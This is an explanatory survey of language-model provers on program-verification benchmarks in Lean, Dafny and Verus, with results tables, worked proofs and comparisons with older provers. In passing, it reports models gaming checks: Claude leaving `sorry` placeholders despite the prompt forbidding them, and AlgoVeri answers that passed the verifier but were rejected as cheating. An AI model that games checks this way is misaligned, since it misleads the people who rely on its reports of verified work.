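The second version added refinement. If all 32 proofs failed, GPT-4o received them in one prompt that asked it to learn from them and write a new proof. It made 16 attempts from this prompt. If those also failed, they went into a new prompt for a second and last round of 16, so a task could take up to 64 attempts. Lohn and Welleck say the prompts contained failed proofs but do not mention error messages, which DafnyBench's repair loop included.

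The third prover used a much smaller model, ntp-ctx-1.3B, with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). In *miniCTX*, Hu, Zhu and Welleck (2024) trained it by fine-tuning DeepSeek-Coder, an open model for writing code, on proofs from Mathlib. They had extracted 307,049 single proof steps from a 2023 copy of the library. The model learned to predict the next tactic from the current goal and the surrounding code.

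Most earlier models of this kind were given only the goal, without the surrounding code. The goal can be enough for theorems about familiar mathematics, whose definitions were in the training data. But a goal that mentions `ins` doesn't show what `ins` does. According to Lohn and Welleck, ntp-ctx-1.3B was the only available tactic model trained to use the surrounding code.

miniCodeProps used best-first search to build whole proofs with a model that suggests one tactic at a time. The search keeps a list of unfinished proofs. At each step it takes the most promising one, gets several possible next tactics from the model, and runs each in Lean. If Lean reports an error, the search discards that tactic. Otherwise, if goals remain, it adds the longer proof to the list. The search succeeds when no goals remain and fails if it reaches its limit first.

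In the usual form of this search, "most promising" means that the model considers the tactics so far the most probable. If the model gave the tactics of an unfinished proof the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₘ, the score is

log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₘ.

Adding logarithms ranks the proofs in the same order as multiplying the probabilities, and it avoids very small numbers. The following example, with invented probabilities, shows how a search might start on the property of `ins`. The tactic `cases`, like `induction`, splits a list into the empty and non-empty cases, but it gives no induction hypothesis.

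| Step | Proof so far | Next tactic (probability) | Lean's response | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing | `cases l` (0.5) | goals remain | 0.50 |
| 1 | nothing | `induction l` (0.3) | goals remain | 0.30 |
| 1 | nothing | `linarith` (0.1) | error | discarded |
| 2 | `cases l` | `simp [ins]` (0.4) | goals remain | 0.20 |
| 3 | `induction l` | `simp [ins]` (0.8) | goals remain | 0.24 |

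At step 2 the search tries `cases l`, the tactic the model ranked highest. This doesn't help, because without an induction hypothesis the same problem remains for a shorter list. The model gives lower probabilities to the tactics that could come next, so the product drops to 0.20. The untried `induction l` now has the highest product, so the search returns to it at step 3 and can then reach the proof above.

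The search can therefore recover from a poor first choice, and a misspelt tactic wastes only one suggestion. But long proofs are harder to find because each added tactic lowers the score. For a proof of 30 tactics, each with a probability of 0.8, the product is about 0.001. The search will first explore every shorter attempt on its list with a higher product, and may use up its budget on them.

### The results

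| Prover | 86 easy tasks | 115 others | All 201 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 32 attempts | 65 (75.6%) | 5 (4.3%) | 70 (34.8%) |
| GPT-4o with refinement | 67 (77.9%) | 8 (7.0%) | 75 (37.3%) |
| ntp-ctx-1.3B with search | 62 (72.1%) | 10 (8.7%) | 72 (35.8%) |

In results from October 2024, all three provers solved about three quarters of the easy tasks and hardly any of the others, so the overall scores mostly reflect how many tasks of each kind the benchmark contains.

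Refinement solved five more tasks, but it also doubled the maximum number of attempts. In a small trial, Lohn and Welleck found that refinement beat 64 independent attempts, which suggests that seeing the failed proofs helped somewhat. They don't give figures for the trial.

The small model solved two more tasks than GPT-4o did without refinement, a difference too small to rank them. Their similar results are striking because GPT-4o is far larger. Lohn and Welleck conclude that training specialised models for proofs about programs is promising, although there is little data to train them on. Besides its training, the small model had the advantage that Lean checked each of its tactics before it went on, whereas GPT-4o had to write a whole proof without any checks. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the training from that of the checking.

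The procedure seems to have mattered a great deal. In the June version of the paper, what appears to be the same small model solved only 38 of the 86 easy tasks with a different search set-up, compared with 62 in the October version. GPT-4 Turbo, also tested in the June version, proved 45 of the 177 properties (25%) with eight attempts per task. The best June result was 48, by Llemma-7B, an open model trained for mathematics.

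One of the June models, based on Pythia 2.8B, was given only the goals, not the code. It solved 44 of the easy tasks, as many as GPT-4 Turbo, which was given the code. This is possible because a model can write `simp [ins]` without being given the definition of `ins`. The name appears in the goal, and Lean looks up the definition. So about half of the easy properties could be proved by guessing the right tactics.

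The provers' results on the really hard tasks are difficult to judge, because the 115 probably include the 24 later additions. In June, no model proved any of the 63 sorting properties, and the best proved two of the 28 termination lemmas, so some of the 5, 8 and 10 successes in October may have been among the additions. Even if all of them were, the best prover solved only 10 of the 24, a much lower rate than on the original 86. If the additions were counted as easy, GPT-4o with refinement would have solved between 61% and 68% of the easy tasks, instead of 78%.

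Older software had done better on what are probably almost the same easy tasks. TIP includes 85 problems from tests of IsaPlanner, an earlier prover, which resemble the 86 easy tasks in number and subject. Claessen and colleagues call these problems relatively easy and say that only 15 require the prover to discover an extra lemma. In *Zeno* (2012), Sonnex, Drossopoulou and Eisenbach reported that their prover, also called Zeno, proved 82 of the 85, each in about two seconds or less. The set then also contained two false statements. Zeno's sample program includes an `ins` function that differs from the one above only in how it treats equal numbers.

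Zeno uses no language model. It applies fixed rules for induction, splitting into cases and guessing useful lemmas. Its authors designed it for this kind of property, but considered other tools better suited to large projects because Zeno could not use lemmas that a person had already proved. GPT-4o was a general-purpose model that also had to write valid Lean. The comparison still shows that automating these proofs was possible long before 2024, and that the language models' failures on them were not due to very difficult mathematics.

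Nobody seems to have published results for a newer model on miniCodeProps. Later work on proving programs correct in Lean has moved to other benchmarks. *Goedel-Code-Prover* (2026), for example, uses *VERINA* and two others. The 37% is therefore still the best published score on the full set of 201 tasks, but it comes from 2024 models, and current ones would very probably do much better.

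## Are simple code properties a fair minimum standard?

Lohn and Welleck describe the properties in miniCodeProps as a "minimum level of competency" for provers built on language models. They compare such a prover to an expert software engineer who works in a large, complicated codebase but should still be able to solve a short, self-contained interview problem. Many earlier benchmarks drew on big verification projects, whose complex dependencies make it hard to tell which skill a model lacks.

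As premises and a conclusion, the argument might run:

1. A prover that people can trust with large programs can also prove basic properties of small ones.
2. The properties in miniCodeProps are basic.
3. The language-model provers of 2024 could not prove most of them.
4. So people should not have trusted those provers with large programs.

Lohn and Welleck conclude only that current methods fail on the benchmark and that the field therefore needs better ones. The comparison with the engineer suggests the stronger conclusion, but each of that conclusion's premises is open to objection.

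### Which properties are basic?

"Minimal" in the title of the miniCodeProps paper could mean the least that a competent prover should manage, or the smallest set of meaningful properties that is too hard for current provers. Lohn and Welleck state their goal in the second sense. A set built for that goal has to contain problems that current provers cannot solve, but those problems need not be basic.

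The low total score comes mostly from the termination and sorting tasks, which are the hardest to call basic. Few employers would set an interview problem that takes an expert hours, as some of the termination lemmas did, or an open challenge like TIP's sorting problems. Lohn and Welleck also say that many properties in the easy group test "bare minimum capabilities". That is a fair description, but the provers solved most of the easy group.

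A short statement can also be difficult to prove. In *Automating Inductive Proofs using Theory Exploration*, Claessen, Johansson and colleagues give the example of a function `rotate n xs`, which moves the first element of a list to the end, n times. The claim is that rotating a list by its own length gives back the same list. For instance, [1, 2, 3] becomes [2, 3, 1], then [3, 1, 2], then [1, 2, 3] again.

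The obvious proof is by induction on the list. Assume the claim for a list `as`, and put one element `a` in front. The first move takes `a` to the end, so the goal becomes

`rotate (length as) (as ++ [a]) = a :: as`.

The induction hypothesis is about rotating `as`, but the goal is about rotating the longer list `as ++ [a]`, so the hypothesis does not apply. The solution is to prove something more general, for every second list `ys`:

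`rotate (length xs) (xs ++ ys) = ys ++ xs`.

Now the first move leaves `rotate (length as) (as ++ (ys ++ [a]))`. The new hypothesis holds for any second list, including `ys ++ [a]`, so this equals `(ys ++ [a]) ++ as`, which is the same as `ys ++ (a :: as)`. That completes the induction step, and the original claim is the case where `ys` is empty. A book from 2005 listed this theorem as a challenge that automatic provers of the time could not meet.

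Such cases have a theoretical explanation. A proof by induction may need an auxiliary lemma whose own proof needs another induction, and no procedure can find the right lemma every time. Johansson, Dixon and Bundy remark in *Case-Analysis for Rippling and Inductive Proof* (2010) that mathematical texts often present such proofs simply as "by induction", although they are far from easy for automatic provers.

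### What older provers could do

The easy group allows a better test of the standard, because Zeno was not the only prover without a language model to have tried TIP's 85 IsaPlanner problems, which are probably almost the same. (Lohn and Welleck do not name the TIP files that they translated, so the match is not certain.) The usual scores on that set are:

| Prover | Proved, out of 85 | How it finds missing lemmas |
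|---|---|---|
| Zeno | 82 | generalises a goal that it cannot prove directly |
| HipSpec | 80 | tests equations about the program, then proves them |
| ACL2s | 74 | generalises a goal that it cannot prove directly |
| IsaPlanner | 47 | generalises a goal that it cannot prove directly |
| Dafny | at least 45 | does not look for them |

IsaPlanner uses a technique called rippling. In the induction step, rippling marks the parts of the goal that differ from the induction hypothesis, then allows only rewrites that bring the goal closer to a form where the hypothesis applies. Johansson and colleagues extended rippling to programs that branch into cases, and the problem set comes from their evaluation.

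Dafny's method is simpler. Leino (2011), in *Automating Induction with an SMT Solver*, added a step that rewrites certain claims before they reach the solver. If the claim is that P(n) holds for every n, Dafny instead asks the solver to prove that

for every n, if P(k) holds for every k smaller than n, then P(n) holds.

The two statements are equivalent, and the solver can work on the second without any built-in support for induction. Dafny does this by default when n is an argument of a recursive function.

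The factorial function is defined by Fac(n) = 1 if n is at most 1, and Fac(n) = Fac(n − 1) · n otherwise. To prove that Fac(n) is always at least 1, the solver looks for a counterexample s, for which Fac(s) is below 1 although Fac(k) is at least 1 for every k from 0 up to s − 1. If s is at most 1, then Fac(s) is 1, a contradiction. If s is larger, then Fac(s) is Fac(s − 1) · s, a product of two positive whole numbers, which cannot be below 1. No counterexample exists, so the claim is proved.

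Dafny proved 45 of the first 47 problems, the ones that IsaPlanner could solve, and Leino reports no results for the other 38. Later papers usually give Dafny's score as 45 out of 85, which understates it because Dafny may have been able to prove some of those 38. Claessen and colleagues say that 67 of the 85 need no extra lemma.

One of the two statements Dafny failed to prove was that sorting a list does not change its length. To prove it, Leino had to point Dafny to an earlier problem in the set, probably the fact about `ins` that GPT-4 proved in Lean, and add a case distinction by hand. Leino was unsure whether the rules allowed provers to use earlier problems as lemmas. With that help, Dafny would also have proved the other statement, that a mirrored tree has the same height as the original.

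*Automating Induction for Solving Horn Clauses* (2016) points out that the provers that scored above 70 all looked for missing lemmas themselves. Claessen and colleagues' prover, HipSpec, starts with the program and turns to the user's claim later. It builds many small expressions from the program's functions and evaluates them on random inputs, usually 100 times. If two expressions always agree, it conjectures that they are equal. It then tries to prove these conjectures by induction and uses the ones it proves as lemmas. This way, it found the general statement about `rotate` and proved the original theorem in a total of 17 seconds.

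By 2020 an SMT solver could do nearly as well. In *Theory Exploration Powered By Deductive Synthesis* (2020), CVC4 with induction enabled proved 79 of 87 problems in a version of the same set.

Given these results, the easy group seems a fair minimum standard. A user could reasonably have expected a new prover to do better than GPT-4o's 78%.

The conditions differed, though. Each older prover used its own logic, with slightly different definitions of the functions, and some had help. Sonnex and colleagues gave ACL2s facts about the types of its functions. Without those facts, it would have failed on seven more problems. Claessen and colleagues changed a setting so that HipSpec could prove one of the 80 properties it proved.

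Developers could also have tuned their provers to such a well-known set. Sonnex and colleagues knew of this risk and wrote 71 more problems, some of which ACL2s could prove and Zeno could not.

### Easy for whom?

The difficulty labels in miniCodeProps reflect how hard the proofs are for people. For whole groups of tasks, they predicted the results of 2024 well. For single problems, human judgement is less reliable. The older provers failed on some statements that most people would find obvious:

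| Statement | Proved by | Not proved by |
|---|---|---|
| x · 1 = x | Zeno, IsaPlanner | ACL2s |
| The sum of two even numbers is even | ACL2s | Zeno |
| Sorting a sorted list again changes nothing | Zeno | IsaPlanner, ACL2s |
| Insertion sort returns an ordered list | Zeno | HipSpec |

The failures come from how the provers work. Zeno's induction hypothesis covers only the next smaller number, but evenness repeats in steps of two, so the proof needs a hypothesis about the number two below. HipSpec looks only for equations, but to show that insertion sort works, it would need a conditional lemma stating that if a list is ordered, it stays ordered after a number is inserted.

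Even a change of name can affect whether a prover succeeds. Sonnex and colleagues wrote a sorting program in which two differently named functions made the same comparison. A person would soon see that the functions were equivalent, but the prover ACL2s went into an infinite loop.

Language models have different weaknesses from these provers. For example, a misspelt tactic spoiled one of GPT-4's attempts at the `ins` property. Language models may also differ from each other. The small model ntp-ctx-1.3B did slightly worse than GPT-4o on the easy tasks and slightly better on the rest, but chance could explain those differences.

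ACL2s also casts doubt on the premise that a prover fit for large programs can prove basic properties of small ones. People had used it to verify real-world systems, yet it could not prove that x · 1 = x. Provers can differ in this way from engineers, who can almost certainly solve simple exercises if they can write complex software, because both tasks draw on the same skills.

However, a person using ACL2s on a large project can supply the facts it fails to find, such as x · 1 = x. A prover working alone has nobody to fill such gaps, and a large proof may contain thousands of small steps. The premise is therefore much more plausible for a prover meant to work without help. Lohn and Welleck hope for provers of this kind, which would need a person only to write or check the statement.

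### A score depends on the method

A failure under a fixed budget shows only that one procedure did not find a proof. A different procedure might find one with the same model, as apparently happened when Lohn and Welleck changed the small model's search.

A later experiment, in *Can LLM Aid in Solving Constraints with Inductive Definitions?* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026), shows the effect more clearly. A language model suggests lemmas and an SMT solver checks them. One set of 241 problems includes some from the IsaPlanner collection and some from harder collections. On its own, the solver cvc5 proved 150 of them, but it could not prove the familiar fact that x · y = y · x from the recursive definitions.

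Feng and colleagues compared two ways of asking a model for lemmas. One was a plain request for helpful lemmas. The other used more detailed prompts, with instructions to work through the induction step one equation at a time and turn any step it could not justify into a lemma, or to look for a simpler, more general goal. Each approach allowed up to six queries at a time.

| Model | Plain prompt | Detailed prompts |
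|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 160 of 241 | 212 of 241 |
| GPT-5 | 180 of 241 | 212 of 241 |

With the plain prompt, GPT-5 was clearly better than Qwen, a cheaper open model. With the detailed prompts, the two were level, and both did better than GPT-5 had with the plain prompt. Anyone who saw only the plain-prompt results would have underestimated both models, especially Qwen.

A score is therefore a lower limit on what a model can do. It is a better guide to what a prover can do, if "prover" means the model together with its prompts, search and budget, since that is what a user would run. Lohn and Welleck describe the results as a failure of current methods, and they expected provers to improve on the benchmark in the near future.

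The miniCodeProps paper gives cost as one reason for keeping the benchmark small, and a second reason is that more properties of the same kind would probably not change the main conclusions. The second reason holds for the gap between the easy group and the rest, which is about 70 percentage points. But the standard error of the best overall score is about 3.4 points, so 201 tasks are too few to rank provers with similar scores. The cost argument has become weaker for some methods. For example, Feng and colleagues ran Qwen on 706 problems for about $4.

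### Failing and passing

A minimum standard can be used to reject provers that fail it or to recommend those that pass. The comparison with an interview supports the first use much better than the second, because many people who can solve interview problems could not manage a large codebase.

To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose that 20 of 100 provers are fit for large programs. Of these, 19 pass a test on small properties, and so do 40 of the 80 unfit provers.

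- Of the 41 provers that fail, only one is fit for large programs, or about 2%.
- Of the 59 that pass, 19 are fit, or about 32%.

Before the test, a given prover had a 20% chance of being fit. A pass raises that chance but leaves the prover probably unfit, and a fail makes it almost certainly unfit.

A failure is stronger evidence against a prover when fit provers rarely fail. If there were more cases like ACL2s, and only 12 of the 20 fit provers passed, then 8 of the 48 provers that failed would be fit. That is about 17%, only slightly below the 20% of all provers that are fit. A test that includes very hard problems has the same weakness, because good provers fail those too. A low score on the easy group is therefore stronger evidence against a prover than an equally low score on the sorting properties.

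Zeno and HipSpec show that passing a simple benchmark can be weak evidence of a prover's ability. They scored almost the same on the IsaPlanner set. Claessen and colleagues also tested both on 50 harder theorems about lists and numbers, most of which need an extra lemma, a more general statement or an unusual form of induction.

| Prover | IsaPlanner set | 50 harder theorems |
|---|---|---|
| HipSpec | 80 of 85 (94%) | 44 of 50 (88%) |
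| Zeno | 82 of 85 (96%) | 21 of 50 (42%) |

This difference did not appear on the easy set, where Zeno did slightly better. The harder theorems were still short statements about small functions, so doing well on the easy set did not reliably predict success even at the next level of difficulty.

Nagashima, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Template-Based Conjecturing for Automated Induction in Isabelle/HOL*, found a similar drop. Their prover solved 60% of the IsaPlanner set before it began to guess lemmas, but struggled with TIP's most difficult group even when it could guess them. (Part of the drop may be due to the shorter time limits that they set for the difficult group.)

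Lohn and Welleck do not claim that a pass shows more than this. They chose TIP partly so that the problems would interest people who work on verification, and they call success on miniCodeProps "only a proxy" for success on realistic code. The benchmark is therefore most useful for finding weak provers, and its easy group is the fairest part for that purpose. GPT-4o's failures on that group were a good reason not to leave large proofs to it unaided, and a better one than the overall score of 37%.

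## Why was Lean so much harder for models than Dafny?

In 2025, language models were much better at producing verified programs in Dafny than in Lean. That September, Bursuc and colleagues published tests of nine models in Dafny, Verus and Lean. Counting a task as solved if any of the nine models solved it, the success rate was 82.2% in Dafny, 44.3% in Verus and 26.8% in Lean. Some of the difference arose because the tasks were not equally hard in the three languages, but Dafny was also well ahead on a later benchmark with matching specifications. The most important reason is probably that Dafny's solver finds most of the small proof steps automatically, while in Lean the model has to supply them.

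### New benchmarks in Lean

After miniCodeProps, several groups built Lean benchmarks in which the model may also have to write the program or its specification.

VERINA has 189 tasks. Ye and colleagues translated 49 of them by hand from the dafny-synthesis collection and 59 from Clover with the help of a language model. The other 81 are harder and come from student work in a theorem-proving course. In the first version of the paper, the best model found proofs for 3.6% of the tasks with one attempt each. A later version raised this to 4.9%, the figure for o3 given earlier. Goedel Prover V2, a model trained to prove mathematical theorems, reached 11.2%. The best result after 64 rounds of correction with Lean's error messages was 20.1%.

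CLEVER, by Thakur, Lee and colleagues (2025), has 161 tasks based on HumanEval, a set of Python exercises by Chen and colleagues. In the first stage of the full task, the model writes a specification from an English description and proves it equivalent to a hidden reference specification. In the second, it writes a program and proves it correct. In the first tests, the best system completed both stages for only one task.

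FVAPPS, by Dougherty and Mehta (2025), is much larger, with 4,715 tasks. A language model produced the specifications from a collection of Python problems called APPS, and Ye and colleagues criticise the lack of human checking. In one group of tasks, the model must write a heap's insert and remove operations, then prove that removing all the numbers gives a sorted list. GPT-5 solved 38.0% of the 4,006 tasks that Bursuc and colleagues tried. They reported this result separately because the specifications are weaker and allow more trivial solutions.

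### The same models in three languages

Unlike a benchmark that exists only in Lean, Bursuc and colleagues' study allows a comparison between languages, which is needed to tell whether Lean was the reason for low scores. Their benchmark has 12,504 specifications: 3,029 in Dafny, 2,334 in Verus and 7,141 in Lean. They took these from existing benchmarks, programming problems and the documentation of NumPy, a Python library for numerical work. Language models translated many of them from one language into another. After removing faulty and badly formatted tasks, Bursuc and colleagues had 10,868 left for their experiments.

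The model wrote both the program and the proof, and could change the program between attempts to make the proof easier. It had five attempts, or ten on BigNum, a set of tasks about arithmetic on very large numbers.

| Source of the tasks | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerifiedCogen (Rust programs) | 95.9% | 77.9% | 44.2% |
| HumanEval | 93.2% | 26.1% | 8.1% |
| VERINA | 87.3% | 46.8% | 25.4% |
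| APPS | 83.0% | 38.8% | 38.5% |
| NumPy Triple | 77.9% | 55.8% | 7.6% |
| NumPy Simple | 75.9% | 37.9% | 52.5% |
| DafnyBench | 71.9% | 34.8% | 34.1% |
| BigNum | 48.4% | 4.8% | 12.9% |
| All, at least one of nine models | 82.2% | 44.3% | 26.8% |
| All, best single model | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 17.9% (GPT-5) |

The rows for individual sources also count a task as solved if at least one model solved it. With nine models and five attempts each, most tasks had up to 45 attempts, so the bottom row better indicates what one model could do. The figures for the eight sources imply a Dafny total of about 80%, slightly below the published 82.2%. The DafnyBench row can't be compared with the benchmark's usual scores, because here the model also had to write the program.

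Dafny has the highest success rate in every row. The order of Verus and Lean is less clear. The models did better in Lean than in Verus on NumPy Simple and BigNum, and about equally well in both on APPS and DafnyBench. Lean's total is lower because of NumPy Triple, whose 603 tasks depend on `mvcgen`, a Lean feature that was new at the time. Without these tasks, the totals would be about 33% for Lean, 40% for Verus and 81% for Dafny.

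A high score in Dafny did not guarantee a high score in Verus or Lean. GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 mini scored about the same in Dafny, at 66.1% and 66.9%, but GPT-5 solved almost twice as many tasks as GPT-5 mini in Verus and three times as many in Lean.

Bursuc and colleagues also found that models could usually write a program but had more trouble with the proof. Longer answers failed more often, while the length of the specification was a poor predictor of failure. For VERINA's tasks in Dafny and Verus, adding an English description to the formal specification did not help.

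### Were the tasks equally hard?

Tasks from the same source can have stricter specifications in one language than in another. One task in Bursuc and colleagues' benchmark is to find the length of the longest increasing subsequence of an array. For 3, 1, 4, 2, 5, the answer is 3, because 3, 4, 5 appear in that order and no increasing subsequence is longer. The Lean specification requires the right answer. *AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Dafny and Verus specifications require only a result between 0 and the length of the array, so a program that always returns 0 meets them.

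The HumanEval row has a similar problem. Its Lean tasks use specifications that people wrote for CLEVER, whereas a language model derived the Dafny specifications from the Python exercises. The row's gap of 85 percentage points is therefore weak evidence of a difference between the languages.

Zhao and colleagues built AlgoVeri to remove such differences. Experts wrote equivalent specifications in Dafny, Verus and Lean for 77 textbook algorithms, including sorting, search trees and finding the maximum flow through a network. The model writes both the program and the proof, and receives error messages for up to 15 rounds. If the verifier accepts the answer, another language model checks that the program uses the requested algorithm and that the answer doesn't cheat.

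| Model | Runs and rounds | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 1 run of 8 rounds | 33 of 77 | 9 of 77 | 9 of 77 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 run of 15 rounds | 31 of 77 | 19 of 77 | 6 of 77 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10 runs of 15 rounds | 22 of 77 | 8 of 77 | 11 of 77 |

Dafny's lead over Lean is still large, so unequal specifications cannot be the whole explanation. The size of the lead depends on whether answers must also pass the second check. Lean accepted 18 of Codex's answers and Dafny accepted 38, but the second check rejected 9 of the Lean answers and 5 of the Dafny ones. Codex solved about twice as many tasks in Dafny as in Lean before this check, and almost four times as many after it.

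Matching specifications across languages may also put Lean at a disadvantage. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some of their Lean specifications are not what an experienced Lean user would write, which can make the proofs harder. With 77 tasks, the results are too imprecise to establish whether Verus or Lean was harder.

### What the solver does unaided

Dafny runs its solver on every answer, even if the model can't prove anything itself. With all annotations removed, Dafny still accepts 37% of the Clover programs in DafnyBench and 44% of those from dafny-synthesis. The 108 easier tasks in VERINA come from the same two collections, and OpenAI's o4-mini proved only 8 of them (7%) in Lean on the first attempt. Dafny without a model did better than a strong model did in Lean, although the two sets of programs are not identical and translation changed how they work.

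Mathematical problems allow a more direct comparison. *miniF2F-Dafny* (Bakšys, Zetzsche and colleagues, 2025) translated miniF2F, a set of 488 problems, from Lean into Dafny. Many come from school competitions and the International Mathematical Olympiad. With an empty proof, Dafny proved 95 of the 244 test problems, or 38.9%. (The first version of the paper, from December 2025, gave 40.6%.) Lean's `grind`, a tactic that combines simplification, arithmetic and splitting into cases, proved 79 of the same problems, or 32.4%.

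One of the 95 is a 1959 Olympiad problem that asks for a proof that 21n + 4 and 14n + 3 never have a common factor greater than 1. Dafny needed only the statement and an empty pair of braces where the proof would go. A proof by hand uses the fact that any number dividing both expressions also divides their difference, 7n + 1, and therefore divides (14n + 3) − 2(7n + 1), which is 1. Bakšys and colleagues print a Lean proof, written by an AI system called Seed-Prover, that takes about 20 lines to carry out these steps. An expert might find a shorter Lean proof.

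Dafny and `grind` both proved the same 67 test problems. Dafny alone proved another 28, and `grind` alone proved 12. If either tool had been equally likely to be the one that proved each of these 40 problems, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. Dafny's lead on this set is therefore probably not due to chance, but it is much smaller than the gap on programs.

The experiment has limits as a measure of automation:

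- Its problems are about mathematics, not loops and arrays, for which Dafny was designed.
- Dafny had no built-in versions of functions such as logarithms, so Bakšys and colleagues supplied 81 definitions. Many state important properties of a function as axioms, which the solver can then use without a hint. Of the 201 problems that Dafny proved in the test and validation sets, 142 did not need these definitions.
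- `grind` is only one of Lean's automatic tactics, and others might prove some of the problems it missed.

The comparison also leaves out the fact that Dafny calls its solver automatically, while `grind` runs only if the model writes it into the proof. Bursuc and colleagues suggest that their Lean prompt should have included examples of new tactics such as `grind`. Models seem to have used Lean's automation poorly in general. Ye and colleagues report that 46 human-written proofs averaged 170 characters because the writers left routine steps to tactics and library theorems. Successful proofs by Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged more than 1,200 characters after 64 rounds of correction.

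### Training and feedback

Bursuc and colleagues think that Lean's low scores come mostly from training, because models had learned Lean mainly from mathematics and not from proofs about programs. Results on miniF2F support this view. Bakšys and colleagues tested eight general-purpose models on its test problems in Dafny, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, proved 62.7% with up to four runs. In Lean, a specialised system called HILBERT had proved 99.2% of the original problems. The comparison isn't fair, because HILBERT was built for such proofs and used far more computing power, but HILBERT's result shows that writing proofs in Lean was not itself beyond language models.

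Training on mathematics also helped models somewhat with proving programs correct. Goedel Prover V2 found more than twice as many proofs on VERINA as o3, but it failed on almost nine tasks in ten. One likely reason for these failures is that, as in miniCodeProps, the library has no theorems about a program's own functions.

Models had little Dafny in their training data too, so a shortage of Lean examples can't fully explain why Lean was harder. Bakšys and colleagues found that the Qwen and GPT-OSS models often confused Dafny's syntax with Lean's.

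Another possible cause is limited feedback. A person writing a Lean proof sees the remaining goal after every tactic, whereas the models in Bursuc and colleagues' study were shown the proof state at most five times per task. More rounds helped on VERINA, though most tasks remained unsolved. Over 64 rounds, o4-mini went from solving 8 of the 108 easier tasks to solving 24, and from 1 of the 81 harder ones to 5.

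Ye and colleagues also tested Copra, a system that builds a proof one tactic at a time and shows the model the result of each step. With o4-mini and a limit of 350,000 tokens per task, Copra proved 7.9% of the tasks. Under the same limit, the same model proved 14.3% when it rewrote the whole proof after each error message. So more frequent feedback was not enough by itself to raise the success rate, at least with this model and this way of searching.

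### Machine arithmetic in Verus

Feedback and Lean training cannot explain the low scores in Verus, which relies on an SMT solver as Dafny does. One difference is that Verus must also prove that no calculation exceeds the integer limit, because it checks Rust programs, whose integers have a fixed size. Dafny's integers have no upper limit.

In the summing loop from the first section, the total is too large for a 32-bit integer once n reaches 65,536, so no Rust program that returns a 32-bit integer can meet the postcondition. The specification needs another precondition, such as n ≤ 65,535, and the proof must show that `s` stays within the limit on every pass. If a translation from Dafny omits the precondition, the task is impossible, because the model may not change the specification.

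Verus also separates the mathematical types used in specifications from those used in running code. In Zhao and colleagues' example of a verified search, a programmer can use the index directly in Dafny, but in Verus has to convert it to a mathematical integer before stating a fact about it.

Translation made this worse. In a quality check, Bursuc and colleagues found problems with mathematical types in 150 of the 440 DafnyBench tasks in Verus. Even if all 150 were impossible, the models would have solved only about 53% of the other 290, compared with 72% of the tasks in Dafny. So these errors can explain some of the gap between Dafny and Verus on these tasks, but probably not all of it.

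Another reason is that models had seen less Verus, which is newer than Dafny. On AlgoVeri, Gemini 3 Flash was still making syntax and type errors in Verus after 15 rounds. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to having to follow both Rust's rules and Verus's own.

### How the proofs failed

In Dafny, Gemini corrected most of its syntax and type errors within a few rounds. It could spend the remaining rounds on invariants and assertions, and its success rate nearly tripled. In Lean, many of its errors came from citing lemmas or tactics that do not exist. When it found a real lemma, it often failed to apply it correctly.

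Ye and colleagues sorted the failed proofs of four models on VERINA by cause:

| Cause of failure | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goals remain open | 78% | 38% | 1% | 13% |
| Placeholder such as `sorry` | 1% | 21% | 49% | 28% |
| Name that Lean does not recognise | 13% | 20% | 23% | 36% |
| Other | 8% | 21% | 28% | 23% |

The models failed in different ways. Gemini's proofs mostly stopped before they were complete. Claude often left a `sorry` in place of the proof, especially on the harder tasks, although the prompt forbade this. o4-mini had the most trouble with names.

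One of o4-mini's failures shows how small the missing step can be. The program removes every copy of a number `t` from a list, so removing 3 from 3, 5, 3, 8 gives 5, 8. In simplified form:

```
def remove : List Nat → Nat → List Nat
  | [], _ => []
  | x :: xs, t =>
    if x = t then remove xs t else x :: remove xs t
```

The task is to prove that `remove` gives the same result as Lean's own `filter`, which keeps the elements that meet a condition. Here the condition is that the element differs from `t`. After 23 rounds of correction, o4-mini's proof used induction on the list:

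```
theorem remove_eq_filter (l : List Nat) (t : Nat) :
    remove l t = l.filter (fun x => x ≠ t) := by
  induction l with
  | nil => simp [remove]
  | cons x xs ih =>
    dsimp [remove]
    simp [ih]
```

The plan is right, and the base case works. In the induction step, `dsimp` replaces `remove` with its definition, and `simp [ih]` uses the induction hypothesis to replace `remove xs t` with the filtered list. Lean then reported that a goal remained. If we write F for the filtered version of `xs`, the goal was

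`(if x = t then F else x :: F) = (x :: xs).filter (fun x => x ≠ t)`.

The two sides are equal, but the reason depends on whether `x` equals `t`. If it does, both sides drop `x` and leave F. If it doesn't, both keep `x` in front of F. In the next round, o4-mini replaced the last line with a case split:

```
    by_cases h : x = t
    case pos => simp [h, ih]
    case neg => simp [h, ih]
```

Lean accepted this proof. The `ins` property in miniCodeProps needed the same kind of split, which GPT-4 made with `split_ifs`. An SMT solver checks both branches of an `if` automatically, so a model working in Dafny would not have had to supply this step.

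## How did DafnyBench scores rise above 90%?

Newer models were much better at correcting their annotations after an error message from Dafny, and researchers developed better procedures for using them. Between June 2024 and June 2026, these changes raised the best published score on all 782 programs from 67.8% to 92.7%. In October 2026, Ma and colleagues reported 95.4% for Claude Opus 4.7 on part of the benchmark.

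*dafny-annotator* (Poesia, Loughridge and Amin, 2024) reports a lower score from the same period, 50.6%, with a much smaller model. It also leaves out every program that Dafny accepts without annotations, so its test was harder than the others in this table.

| Date | Model and procedure | Score | Programs | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Claude 3 Opus, plain repair loop | 67.8% | 782 | Loughridge and colleagues |
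| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned, with search | 50.6% | 83 that need annotations | Poesia and colleagues |
| September 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1, plain repair loop | 89.2% | 782 | Bursuc and colleagues |
| January 2026 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with DafnyPro | 86.2% | 782, with 70 repaired | *DafnyPro* |
| June 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro with AxDafny | 92.7% | 782 | Breen and colleagues |
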